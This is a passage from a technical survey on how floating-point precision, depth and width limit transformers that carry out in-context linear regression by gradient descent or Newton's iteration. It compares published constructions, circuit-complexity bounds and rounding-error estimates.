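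Softmax divides by a sum instead of by a fixed $N$, and rounding can stop that sum from growing too. With 1,024 examples that have equal scores, half labeled 1 and half labeled 0, the denominator in bfloat16 stops at 256, so every weight is $1/256$ instead of $1/1024$. The weighted sum of the 512 labels of 1 should then reach 2, but it stops at 1. The head therefore returns 1 instead of the true average, 0.5. If all 1,024 labels were 1, the two errors would cancel and the head would return the correct average.

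These failures occur only when many terms are added one at a time in a narrow format. With a float32 total, as in the Intel matrix units described earlier, the total in the running example would stop changing only after more than 30 million examples. Adding the terms in pairs, then the pair sums in pairs, and so on, also avoids the problem for a sum of ones, because every partial sum is a power of two when $N$ is a power of two.

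### Constant precision and AC0

Circuit complexity turns this observation into a theorem. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates, and a circuit family has one circuit for each input length. AC0 is the class of problems that a circuit family can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. AC0 circuits can't compute majority, so TC0 is strictly larger.

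Kolaitis and Sengupta cite *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* for the result that a softmax transformer with constant precision and a fixed number of layers can recognize only languages in AC0. This holds even if the transformer's width grows polynomially with the input length and it writes a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens before answering.

The theorem is about formal languages, but it applies to regression through a special case. Suppose every example has input $1$ and label $1$ or $-1$, and the test input is also $1$. One gradient step from zero predicts $\eta$ times the average label, and for odd $N$ the sign of this prediction is the majority label. A constant-precision transformer that matched this sign for every $N$ would compute majority, which the theorem rules out.

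This doesn't rule out a good approximation. The difficult prompts are those with almost balanced labels. Their correct predictions are close to zero, so a wrong sign need not cause much squared error.

Logarithmic precision is the usual remedy because counting to $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. Averaging $N$ numbers of that length needs majority gates, and softmax transformers with logarithmic precision and fixed depth compute only functions in TC0. Logarithmic precision makes averaging possible, but this upper bound alone does not show that a given transformer computes the average.

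A limit that appears as $N$ grows may not matter for prompts of realistic length. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window. Counting that far takes 18 bits, and float32 has a 24-bit significand, so a float32 total can count about 65 times further. In this sense float32 already has logarithmic precision for real prompts, even though its number of bits is constant. Bfloat16 does not, because a bfloat16 total fails within a few hundred examples.

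The finished average needs fewer bits than the running total. If the noise in each label is about as large as the average itself, the average over $N$ examples has a relative sampling error of roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$. At $N = 65{,}536$, this equals the unit roundoff of bfloat16. On shorter prompts, rounding the finished average to bfloat16 adds less error than sampling does.

### Width does not replace precision, but depth can

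One could try to compensate for low precision with longer vectors, by spreading each number's digits over several entries. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this works in padded transformers, where a polynomial number of blank tokens follows the input and gives the network room for parallel work.

Their main condition is that the product of the width and the bits per number, which they call the volume, grows at least as fast as $\log N$, because a token needs about that many bits to identify its position. They also require that a simple algorithm (a Turing machine with logarithmic memory) can construct the network for each input length. Under these conditions and in fixed-point arithmetic, fixed-depth networks with constant precision solve exactly the problems in AC0, and those with growing precision solve exactly the problems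 in TC0. (Both classes carry a matching restriction on the algorithm that builds the circuits.) Replacing softmax with hard attention, which averages only over the highest-scoring tokens, doesn't change which problems the networks can solve, and neither does widening the vectors or adding precision beyond a logarithmic amount.

For regression, this means that a fixed-depth network with constant precision can't average exactly over arbitrarily many examples, even if it is wide. If precision grows, a padded network can compute the exact sum in a gradient step, because adding $N$ numbers and multiplying are both in TC0. However, such a network would not have to resemble the construction in Proposition 1, and ordinary few-shot prompts contain no padding.

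Svete and colleagues also add depth by running a block of layers repeatedly. With constant precision and a number of repetitions proportional to $\log N$, the networks match AC1, which allows circuits of logarithmic depth. That is enough for an exact sum, because adding numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 N$ rounds, or ten for 1,000 examples. Each number then has to occupy several entries of the vector, since a single constant-precision entry could not hold the growing total.

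### What floating-point transformers can represent

The circuit results describe growth rates, whereas Park and colleagues' theorems give explicit lengths for a given format. In their model, all parameters and intermediate results use one floating-point format, sums run from left to right, and softmax subtracts the largest score first, as common software does. The feed-forward sublayers use ReLU. The functions are permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs.

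Let $p$ be the number of stored significand bits, excluding the leading 1. Floating-point transformers can represent every permutation-equivariant function on the format's numbers for sequences of up to $n = 6 \times 2^p - 2$ tokens. For sequences of $n = 9 \times 2^p$ tokens or more, they cannot represent some of these functions. The theorems do not cover lengths in between.

| Format | Every function up to | Not every function from |
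|---|---|---|
| E4M3 | 46 tokens | 72 tokens |
| bfloat16 | 766 tokens | 1,152 tokens |
| float16 | 6,142 tokens | 9,216 tokens |
| float32 | 50 million tokens | 75 million tokens |

Park and colleagues do not discuss regression, but their positive theorem applies to it. With paired tokens and an indicator for the test token, the correctly rounded result of a gradient step and the correctly rounded least-squares prediction are both permutation-equivariant functions of the prompt. Therefore, for any length up to 766 tokens, some bfloat16 transformer computes either one with no error beyond the final rounding.

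The proof uses a very large network, which counts how often every possible token occurs in the prompt and then looks up the answer. In its basic form, the network needs an entry for each possible token, or about $3 \times 10^{14}$ entries for tokens of three bfloat16 numbers. A deeper version can be narrower, but it is still a lookup table and carries out no gradient steps. So at these lengths, bfloat16 precision alone does not rule out accurate results, and the open question is how small a network can be and still produce them.

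The negative theorem uses prompts with many copies of one token followed by many copies of another. In bfloat16, 384 copies of the first and 768 of the second are enough that changing the last copy of the first token into the second has no effect on the outputs at any other position, because the change is lost when the sums are rounded. This failure is mild for gradient descent. Replacing one of 1,152 examples shifts the average by less than 0.1% of the difference between the two examples' contributions, while rounding to bfloat16 allows a relative error of 0.4%. The shift would matter only if the contributions nearly cancelled.

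Rounding also makes the order of the examples matter. In Proposition 1 it doesn't, because exact addition gives the same sum in any order. In bfloat16, one contribution of 256 followed by 256 contributions of 1 sums to 256, but the reverse order gives 512. Park and colleagues prove that a floating-point transformer can use such differences to recover the order of distinct tokens, except for the first two, whose order never affects a sum. This adds expressive power but is unwelcome in regression, where the order of the examples carries no information.

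They also show that adding any nonzero position code to a floating-point input makes some different inputs identical. The regression constructions largely avoid this loss because they keep position codes in separate entries.

### Softmax as a selector

Several constructions use attention to copy a token, and this needs softmax to behave like hard attention. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, give a general method for the conversion. If the highest score exceeds every lower score by at least $\beta$, the softmax weights over $n$ tokens differ from the hard-attention weights by at most

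$$2n e^{-\beta}$$

in total. Multiplying both the query and the key matrix by $c$ multiplies the gap by $c^2$. For the copying layer of Proposition 3, this bound gives almost the same scaling as the earlier calculation.

The method works in low precision only because of how Brösamle and Eckstein design their networks. All entries of the residual stream are $-1$, 0 or 1, so the scores have clear gaps. After each attention sublayer, a feed-forward sublayer moves every entry that is off by at most $1/4$ back to the nearest of these three values. Errors from softmax and rounding therefore disappear before the next layer. The attention weights need at least four stored significand bits, and the other activations need only one, plus enough exponent bits to represent $c$. For 65,536 tokens and keys of length 128, $c$ is about 13. In bfloat16 the rounding of attention weights is harmless up to $2^{126}$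 tokens, but the depth and width of the networks must grow with the logarithm of the context length.

These networks recognize regular languages and simulate Turing machines. Their method carries over to only one part of a regression construction, choosing which token to copy. The copied labels and the gradient sum can take many values, and a sublayer that restores all of them would have to grow with the number of possible values. The heads also never combine different values, because either one token has the highest score or all tokens with the highest score hold the same value. Gradient descent, however, needs an average of examples that differ.

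Brösamle and Eckstein also show how a construction designed for logarithmic precision can fail in floating-point formats. An earlier simulation of Turing machines identifies position $i$ by the vector $(i, 1, -i, -1)$, scaled to length 1. In exact arithmetic, each such vector has its largest dot product with itself. After rounding to bfloat16, the vector for position 7 has a larger dot product with the vector for position 6 than with itself. The first such error is at position 8 in float16 and at position 61 in float32. The short codes of $+1$ and $-1$ suggested earlier for Proposition 3 avoid this error because every format represents their entries exactly.

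Their experiments suggest that precision did not limit a trained network's accuracy on at least one long task. They trained six-layer transformers to write out the steps of a search algorithm for Sudoku puzzles. With training sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, these networks became inaccurate well before the maximum length. Switching from bfloat16 to float32 activations made almost no difference, whereas adding two layers solved the problem. The task tested copying an algorithm's written steps, so the results are not evidence about averaging.

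Rounding can also turn an average into a selection when nobody intended it. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, study one-layer "limit transformers", an idealization with no maximum length that multiplies every score by $\log N$. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest nonzero gap between two possible scores. After subtracting the highest score, each lower-scoring token contributes at most

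$$\exp(-\gamma \log N) = N^{-\gamma}$$

to the softmax. If the arithmetic sets everything up to $2^{-p}$ to zero, only the highest-scoring tokens remain once $N \ge 2^{p/\gamma}$. With $p = 8$ and $\gamma = 1$ this happens at 256 tokens, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ at 65,536.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. A cut-off of $2^{-8}$ fits a fixed-point format, but bfloat16 represents numbers down to about $2^{-133}$, so with $\gamma = 1$ the corresponding length is far longer than any practical prompt. Standard softmax also has no factor $\log N$, so a longer prompt doesn't widen its score gaps. Izzo and colleagues use the result to study whether transformers trained on short sequences work on longer ones, with tokens from a finite vocabulary. The result does not apply directly to regression, where two scores can be arbitrarily close and $\gamma$ has no positive minimum.

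The factor $\log N$ would still harm the two-head softmax construction long before any weight rounded to zero, because that construction needs small scores and the factor multiplies them by 6.9 at 1,000 examples.

### A task that depends on a single bit

Removing one bit of precision can make some tasks impossible for a transformer. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) prove in *Every Bit Counts* that, for every $p$, one transformer layer can decide whether two strings of $2p - 1$ bits are equal using $p$-bit fixed-point numbers, but not using $(p - 1)$-bit numbers. For example, it needs at least 8 bits of precision to compare 15-bit strings.

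The theorem holds for a single head with scalar values, more than $4p$ tokens, and one specific encoding of the strings in the tokens. It also assumes that the first string, read as a binary number, is no larger than the second. With a plainer input format, the gap is two bits. For floating-point numbers and a related input format, the result is tight for linear attention and almost tight for softmax.

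The proof treats attention as a communication channel. Softmax computes a numerator and a denominator, each stored in $p$ bits, so the tokens of the first string can affect the answer only through these $2p$ bits. To test equality, the layer must distinguish all possible first strings. Strings of $2p - 1$ bits therefore fit, but with one bit less per number only $2p - 2$ bits are available, too few for the same strings. The matching construction compares one half of the strings in the numerator and the other half in the denominator.

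Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained small one-layer networks in float32 and then reduced the precision. On 100-bit strings, average accuracy fell from 100% to 94% at 8-bit precision and 59% at 4-bit precision, where guessing gives 50%. This trend fits the theory, but the theory does not explain all the results. At 4-bit precision, the networks reached only 72% on 15-bit strings, although the channel was wide enough for strings of that length. At 8-bit precision, the channel was too narrow for 100-bit strings, but the networks were still correct on most test cases. Results also varied widely between random seeds.

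Regression doesn't have this kind of threshold. When labels are single numbers, each half of the examples affects the gradient-descent prediction through one number, its part of the attention sum. Each bit the head loses roughly doubles the rounding error in that number. The communication argument also applies to regression, but the loss it implies is gradual because an approximate sum, unlike an approximate comparison of two strings, is still useful.

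### An estimate for one gradient step

None of these papers bounds the number of bits needed for in-context gradient descent or for an in-context version of Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to take fewer steps. Conventional error analysis gives a rough estimate for a single gradient step.

The worst-case error of a sum of $N$ terms, relative to their total size, is about $Nu$, where $u$ is the unit roundoff. This error stays below a target $\delta$ if $u \le \delta/N$, which takes about $\log_2(N/\delta) = \log_2 N + \log_2(1/\delta)$ significand bits. The $\log_2 N$ term is the logarithmic precision of the theory. Storing the finished result needs only $\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits.

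The two-head softmax construction needs more bits because it subtracts one head's output from the other's. With scores scaled by $\varepsilon$, the difference between the heads is of order $\varepsilon$ and each head's rounding error is of order $u$, so the relative rounding error is about $u/\varepsilon$. The exponential is not exactly linear, which adds a relative error of about $\varepsilon^2$. The two errors are equal at $\varepsilon = u^{1/3}$, where both are about $u^{2/3}$. This loses a third of the digits, as the GeLU product does.

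| Quantity | Significand bits for relative error $\delta$ | For $N = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Running total over the examples | $\log_2(N/\delta)$ | 17 |
| Stored result with linear attention | $\log_2(1/\delta)$ | 7 |
| Stored head outputs with two softmax heads | $1.5\log_2(1/\delta)$ | 10 |

By this estimate, summing in float32 and storing the results in bfloat16 is enough for a linear-attention step with 1% error. The softmax version would need float16 for the head outputs, provided they stay within float16's range.

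In the running example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, rounding the two head outputs to bfloat16 changes the prediction from 0.149 to 0.156, an error of 5%. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the outputs are 3.0015 and 2.9985, which both round to 3, so the prediction is zero. The limit of infinitely small scores is therefore the worst choice in finite precision, although it is optimal in the theory of He and colleagues. Their trained two-head model stopped at a factor of 0.13, close to the estimate of 0.16 for bfloat16, but their results give no evidence that rounding was the reason.

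## Width and depth that grow with the problem

Each gradient step in Proposition 1 uses one layer, so a problem that needs 500 steps needs 500 layers. Other constructions need fewer layers, but most of them need longer token vectors or a more elaborate input. The required width and depth depend on the input dimension $d$, the number of examples $N$, the condition number $\kappa$ and the error $\varepsilon$.

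### Layers for gradient descent

The number of steps depends mainly on $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For squared error, the Hessian is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the examples, and its eigenvalues measure the loss's curvature in different directions. One step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The learning rate must therefore stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, or the error in the direction of greatest curvature grows.

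The running example has one dimension, so $\kappa = 1$ and a single step with $\eta = 0.4$ reaches the answer. If the inputs instead have two dimensions and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, then $\kappa = 100$, and a step with $\eta = 1$ removes all the error in the steep direction but only 1% in the flat one. Reducing the flat error to $\varepsilon = 0.001$ of its starting size takes about $\kappa \ln(1/\varepsilon) \approx 690$ steps. The best fixed learning rate, $2/(\lambda_{\max} + \lambda_{\min})$, halves this to 346.

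Bai and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a complete network. Their transformer approximates ridge regression with at most three heads per layer, a width proportional to $d$, and

$$L = \left\lceil 2\kappa \ln\frac{B_x B_w}{2\varepsilon} \right\rceil + 1$$

layers. Here $B_x$ limits the length of the inputs, $B_w/2$ limits the length of the solution, and $\varepsilon$ is the absolute error of the prediction. With $B_x B_w = 1$, $\kappa = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives 1,244 layers. About half would do, since the error shrinks by a factor of at least $1 - 1/\kappa$ per step and the formula assumes only half that progress.

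If each of Kimi Linear's 27 attention layers performed one gradient step, 58% of the error in the flat direction would remain at $\kappa = 100$, even with the best fixed learning rate. Those 27 steps reach $\varepsilon = 0.001$ only if $\kappa$ is below about 8.

Even well-behaved inputs can exceed this. The distribution of standard Gaussian inputs has $\kappa = 1$, but the examples in one prompt vary more in some directions than in others by chance. For large $d$, random matrix theory gives a condition number of about 34 when $N = 2d$ and 3.7 when $N = 10d$.

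Noise helps because ridge regression is then the appropriate method, and its penalty $\lambda$ is added to every eigenvalue, which lowers the condition number $\kappa$. A penalty of 0.1 turns the eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 into 1.1 and 0.11, so $\kappa$ falls from 100 to 10. For Gaussian data with a fixed noise level, Bai and colleagues prove that the number of layers needs to grow only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

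Other losses require more heads or layers. For logistic regression, the bound on the number of heads grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, because a sum of ReLUs can only approximate the gradient. For the Lasso, a form of regression that favours solutions with many zeros, the number of layers grows as $1/\varepsilon$.

### Different weights in every layer

The count of 346 assumes one learning rate for all steps. In a stack of separate layers, each layer has its own projection matrix and so can have its own $\eta$. If the range of eigenvalues is known in advance, a classical choice of learning rates based on Chebyshev polynomials reduces the error after $K$ steps to at most

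$$2\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa} - 1}{\sqrt{\kappa} + 1}\right)^{K}$$

of its starting size. For $\kappa = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ this takes 38 layers, and 27 layers leave only 0.9% of the error. None of the constructions uses this schedule, but it fits Proposition 1 without any change to the architecture. It is delicate in low precision, however. One of the 38 layers has a learning rate of about $96/\lambda_{\max}$, which multiplies the error in the steepest direction by 95, and the result is accurate only if the other layers cancel this growth.

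Von Oswald and colleagues describe another shortcut, which they call GD++. Besides updating the labels, each layer also changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a small constant. This shrinks the inputs most in the steepest directions. In the two-dimensional example, a $\gamma$ that halves the inputs in the steep direction lowers its eigenvalue from 1 to 0.25 and barely changes the other, so one layer reduces $\kappa$ from 100 to about 25. GD++ needs no extra width because the layer overwrites the inputs, just as Proposition 1 overwrites the labels.

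### Newton's iteration

Least squares has the closed-form solution $S^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i$, where $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. Newton's iteration approximates the inverse using only products and sums:

$$M \leftarrow 2M - M S M.$$

In the running example, $S = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $\sum_i y_i x_i = 10$. Starting from $M = 0.1$, the iteration gives:

| Iterations | $M$ | Relative error, $1 - 5M$ | Prediction for the input 3 |
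|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 0.0039 | 5.977 |
| 4 | 0.199997 | 0.000015 | 5.9999 |

Each Newton iteration squares the relative error, whereas a gradient step multiplies it by a constant. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) state that the number of Newton iterations grows as $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They compared the two algorithms on 20-dimensional data whose covariance had half its eigenvalues at 100 and half at 1. Gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge, while 21 Newton iterations were enough.

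The starting point affects the count. Both published constructions begin with $M = \alpha S$. If $\alpha = 1/\lambda_{\max}^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is now the largest eigenvalue of $S$, the relative error in the flattest direction starts at $1 - 1/\kappa^2$, and 17 iterations bring it below 0.001 at $\kappa = 100$. A multiple of the identity matrix would be a better start and would need only 10. (Fu and colleagues print $\alpha = 2/\lambda_{\max}^2$, but with exactly this value the estimate in the steepest direction drops to zero after one iteration and stays there. Any smaller positive value works.)

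Their network never writes $M$ down. Each example's token holds $x_j$ and $M x_j$, so the examples together carry the information. With keys $M x_j$, queries $x_t$ and values $M x_j$, attention returns

$$\sum_j M x_j\,(M x_j)^\top x_t = M S M x_t,$$

because $M$ is symmetric. One layer therefore performs one iteration, at a width proportional to $d$. Three layers prepare the starting point and five read out the prediction, so $k$ iterations take $k + 8$ layers. Like the construction of Bai and colleagues, this one uses ReLU attention without a causal mask. (The proof sketch gives both heads the same value matrix, which would produce the absolute value of each score. The heads need opposite signs.)

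*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses linear attention with two heads, a width of $4d + 3$, and $T + 3$ layers for $T$ iterations. It defines $\kappa$ by singular values, which gives the same number for the matrix inverted here.

Their input resembles a normal prompt less than paired tokens do. The first $d$ tokens hold three copies of a $d \times d$ identity matrix, one column per token, as storage for $M$ and other intermediate results. The $d$ entries of the test input are also spread over these tokens, one entry in each, rather than placed in a token of their own.

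Giannou and colleagues also explain why so few layers can be enough. A linear-attention layer multiplies three quantities that depend on its input, so its output can contain third powers of the input, and two layers can produce ninth powers. Gradient descent adds only one power of $S$ per step. By this count alone, matching the accuracy of the 38-step Chebyshev schedule would take at least four linear-attention layers, though four may not be enough.

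For logistic regression, each step of Newton's method needs the gradient, the Hessian and its inverse. Giannou and colleagues approximate these with linear attention and ReLU layers, using $11 + 2k$ layers per step, where $k$ is the number of iterations used for the inverse. The width grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed per step, but the final weights have an error of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The width therefore grows as the inverse eighth power of the final error, which agrees with the figure in their introduction, and halving the final error requires 256 times the width.

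In the experiments, each Newton step counts as 13 layers, which is enough for only one inversion iteration. With the penalty of 0.1 used there and inputs of length at most 1, the Hessian's condition number is at most 3.5. Even then, for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound allows the number of inversion iterations $k$ to be about 8, which takes 27 layers per step.

### The sizes compared

The last column of the table uses $\kappa = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $N = 40$.

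| Construction | Width | Layers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues, gradient descent | $d + 1$ | One per step, about $\kappa\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 690 |
| Bai and colleagues, gradient descent | A constant multiple of $d$ | $\lceil 2\kappa\ln(B_xB_w/2\varepsilon)\rceil + 1$ | 1,244 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, one pass of gradient steps | $4d + 3$ plus positions | $9N$ | 360 |
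| Akyürek and colleagues, ridge updates | $3d^2 + 5d + 3$ plus positions | $13N$ | 520 |
| Fu and colleagues, Newton | A constant multiple of $d$ | $k + 8$ | 25 |
| Giannou and colleagues, Newton | $4d + 3$ | $T + 3$ | 20 |

In the two rows for Akyürek and colleagues, depth depends on $N$ because their network processes the examples one after another. One pass of gradient steps has no guaranteed accuracy, so its 360 layers may not reach an error of 0.001. The ridge construction uses a formula for how an inverse matrix changes when one example is added, so its depth does not depend on $\kappa$ or $\varepsilon$, though the arithmetic inside each layer is still approximate.

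The ridge construction needs a large width because every token must have room for several $d \times d$ matrices. A width of 4,096 allows $d = 36$, which takes 4,071 entries, but not $d = 37$. The same width would hold the gradient layout or Giannou and colleagues' Newton layout up to $d = 1{,}023$, and Proposition 1 up to $d = 4{,}095$. The limits for Akyürek and colleagues do not include the position vectors, which take additional entries.

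Akyürek and colleagues describe the number of layers as modest, which is fair for a single update. But the construction needs nine layers per example, and the trained network in their main experiments had 16 layers and read 40 examples. That is enough depth for one gradient step and part of another, so the network must have learned a different algorithm.

The Newton constructions need 20 or 25 layers and are the only ones in the table that fit into Kimi Linear's 27. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate is therefore an unlikely explanation for accurate solutions of badly conditioned problems. But a depth of a few dozen layers does not rule out gradient steps in general, since the schedule that uses them needs only 38 layers.

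### Reusing layers

A looped transformer applies the same layer, or block of layers, several times. The construction in Proposition 1 can be looped this way because every step uses the same weights, so the number of steps can vary with the problem while the number of parameters stays fixed. A problem that needs 690 steps still takes 690 passes, and standard language models apply each layer only once per token.

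Von Oswald and colleagues took a single linear-attention layer trained for one step and applied it repeatedly. The loss soon diverged, as did the loss for gradient descent with the learning rate that was best for one step. When they multiplied both updates by 0.75, both losses fell steadily over 50 steps, and the two curves agreed.

A calculation for Gaussian inputs suggests why. With ten examples in ten dimensions, the best learning rate for a single step is $10/21 \approx 0.48$, by the formula of Ahn and colleagues. Repeated steps diverge on any prompt whose largest eigenvalue exceeds $2/0.48 \approx 4.2$. That is the case for a few percent of prompts, enough to dominate the average loss after many steps. Scaling the update by 0.75 raises the threshold to 5.6, which hardly any prompt exceeds. (Their inputs were uniform, so the exact shares will differ.)

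A looped model also cannot use a different learning rate in each layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a looped model with ten passes through one layer, and it performed worse than a model with five separate layers. They attribute the difference to the five-layer model's separate learning rates and values of $\gamma$.

Newton's iteration can also be looped. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier looped construction that uses 13 layers per iteration, so its 17 iterations would need 221 layer passes but only 13 layers of weights.

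### Prompts of a different length

Because of the factor $1/N$ in $P = (\eta/N) I$, a network built for prompts of $N_0$ examples takes steps with learning rate $\eta N/N_0$ on a prompt of $N$ examples. Over many layers, this change in learning rate can determine whether the network converges.

Suppose $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$ and $N_0 = 40$. The network converges on prompts of up to 80 examples with a similar Hessian. With 100 examples, each layer multiplies the error in the steepest direction by $-1.5$, and after 27 layers that error has grown about 57,000-fold. Choosing the weights for the longest expected prompt prevents this, but a prompt one tenth as long then needs ten times as many layers.

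A change of length affects Newton's iteration much less. In Giannou and colleagues' construction, $N$ affects the weights only through the starting factor $\alpha$, which must stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}^2$ for the unscaled sum $S$. If $\alpha$ is set for the longest prompt, a prompt one tenth as long needs about seven extra iterations.

Bai and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by the actual $N$ inside the attention layer, much as softmax does. Fu and colleagues put $N$ in their value matrices but remark that the network could count the examples instead.

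### A transformer inside a transformer

*Trainable Transformer in Transformer* replaces linear regression with a larger inner model, another transformer. Its hand-built network, TinT, has fewer than 2 billion parameters and simulates fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter language model in a single forward pass. That is up to 16 parameters for every one in the inner model. According to the paper, earlier methods would have required trillions of parameters for a much simpler inner model.

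A network can't change its own weights during a forward pass, so TinT receives the inner model's weights as extra tokens. To multiply a matrix by a vector, attention computes the dot product of each row with the vector. Each extra token holds four rows, so a $768 \times 768$ matrix takes 192 tokens, and TinT's vectors are four times as long as the inner model's. The heads split the dot products between them, which produces partial results. A full linear layer that added these up would have 9.4 million parameters at a width of 3,072, but TinT uses their regular layout to do it with about 0.8 million.

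TinT keeps its size down by computing only an approximate gradient. It ignores the effect of each weight on the attention scores, updates only the inner model's value matrices within attention, and replaces the derivative of layer normalization $f$ with a difference:

$$\frac{f(x + h g) - f(x)}{h},$$

where $g$ is the gradient coming from the next layer and $h$ is a small number. The paper gives the error of this approximation as proportional to $h$. Rounding adds an error of about $u/h$, since the two terms are nearly equal. For entries around 1, the best choice is $h \approx \sqrt{u}$, which gives an error of roughly 6% in bfloat16 and 0.02% in float32.

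The simulated training works well despite these shortcuts. With GPT-2 as the inner model and half of each text as training data, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 24.9 to 24.3, compared with 24.0 for real fine-tuning. On seven text classification tasks with 32 examples each, the 125-million-parameter OPT model averaged 50.5% accuracy. Inside TinT it reached 76.4%, compared with 74.6% for real fine-tuning and 75.3% for an ordinary OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters.

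The comparison with the larger OPT model shows that the two approaches can perform equally well, but it doesn't show that the larger model trains a smaller one internally. Unlike a standard language model, TinT needs the extra weight tokens. It also lets training tokens attend to later ones, because each token's label is the token after it. Each gradient step makes TinT deeper, so the experiments stopped at three steps.

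### Rounding error over many layers

A network with hundreds of layers rounds its results hundreds of times. None of these papers works out how the rounding errors build up over the steps, so the following estimates instead apply standard error analysis to the constructions.

Some constructions store the weights $w$ and keep the original labels, including those of Akyürek and colleagues and Bai and colleagues. For full gradient descent in this form, every step compares the current weights with the original data, so later steps correct earlier mistakes. Let $e_t$ be the error of the weights after $t$ steps with $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, and let each step add a rounding error of at most $\delta$. Then

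$$|e_{t+1}| \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)|e_t| + \delta.$$

The bound shrinks until the two effects balance, at $\kappa\delta$. Adding layers doesn't change this floor. If the main error comes from rounding the stored weights, $\delta$ is about $u$ relative to the weights. At $\kappa = 100$, the floor is 39% in bfloat16, 4.9% in float16 and 0.0006% in float32. Bai and colleagues prove that, for general convex losses, the approximation error grows at most in proportion to the number of layers. With their 1,244 layers, that bound is about twelve times the floor.

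Proposition 1 behaves differently because it overwrites the labels. After $t$ layers, a label slot holds only what remains to be explained of the original label, and rounding changes this remainder by some amount $\rho_t$. Nothing in the network records the original value, so the later layers fit the changed one. With enough layers, the prediction is the least-squares prediction for the labels

$$y_j + \sum_t \rho_{j,t},$$

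plus any rounding error in the test token's own slot. Each $\rho_{j,t}$ acts as a permanent change to a label, and the changes add up.

This is usually mild in floating point, because the rounding error is proportional to the number in the slot. On noiseless data the remainders shrink towards zero, and the errors shrink with them. In the running example with $\eta = 0.1$, each layer leaves three quarters of the remainder, so the label errors add up to at most $u(1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots) = 4u$ times the label, or 1.6% in bfloat16. At $\kappa = 100$ the corresponding sum is $100u$ in the flattest direction, the same as the floor for stored weights.

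The value in the test slot grows instead of shrinking, so it limits the accuracy here. If every slot in the running example rounds to bfloat16 after each layer, the prediction reaches 5.96875 after sixteen layers and stays there, because each remaining step is less than half of $1/32$, the spacing between bfloat16 values of this size.

Fixed-point numbers lack this protection because their spacing stays the same as the remainders shrink. With 12 bits after the binary point, the two labels in the running example stop changing after about 30 layers, one at two spacings above zero and the other at one spacing above zero. The attention layer still treats them as unexplained error, so each further layer adds 0.00024 to the prediction, and the total added grows without limit.

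Noisy labels cause a similar problem in floating point, because the remainders shrink only to the part of the labels that no linear function can fit. Each layer can add an error of up to $u$ times this noise, so in bfloat16 the total error could reach 39% of the noise level after 100 layers.

Newton's iteration normally corrects its own rounding errors, but Fu and colleagues' version does not. Their layer relies on $M$ being symmetric and actually computes $2M - M S M^\top$. Suppose that $S$ is the identity matrix, so that the correct $M$ is the identity too, and that rounding has introduced a small error $f$:

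$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & f \\ -f & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 2M - M M^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - f^2 & 2f \\ -2f & 1 - f^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The error doubles with each layer, so over the 17 iterations needed at $\kappa = 100$, an initial error grows by a factor of about 131,000. An initial error of $u$ grows to 0.8% in float32 and overwhelms the result in float16 or bfloat16.

Swapping the keys and queries fixes this. With keys $x_j$ and queries $M x_t$, the layer computes $2M - M S M$. The output is the same as before in exact arithmetic, but in the example above the off-diagonal error now disappears after one iteration, leaving only an error of $f^2$ on the diagonal.

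## The accuracy that regression-trained transformers reach

The constructions show what a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights, but experiments are needed to test whether training finds such a setting. Most of these experiments use regression-trained transformers, small networks trained only on sequences of regression examples. Early experiments found a close match with the constructions, but they compared losses and predictions on a scale too coarse to show small numerical errors. Later work found that the accuracy of such networks falls well short of float32 precision.

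### Trained weights next to constructed weights

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on their usual task, with ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions and new random problems at every training step. For comparison, they took the weights of Proposition 1 with $W_0 = 0$ and searched for the learning rate with the lowest average loss over 10,000 problems.

On 10,000 new prompts, the predictions of the two layers agreed very closely over a wide range of training settings, as did the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the test input. Because each prediction is linear in the test input, its derivative is the weight vector that the layer has in effect learned from the prompt.

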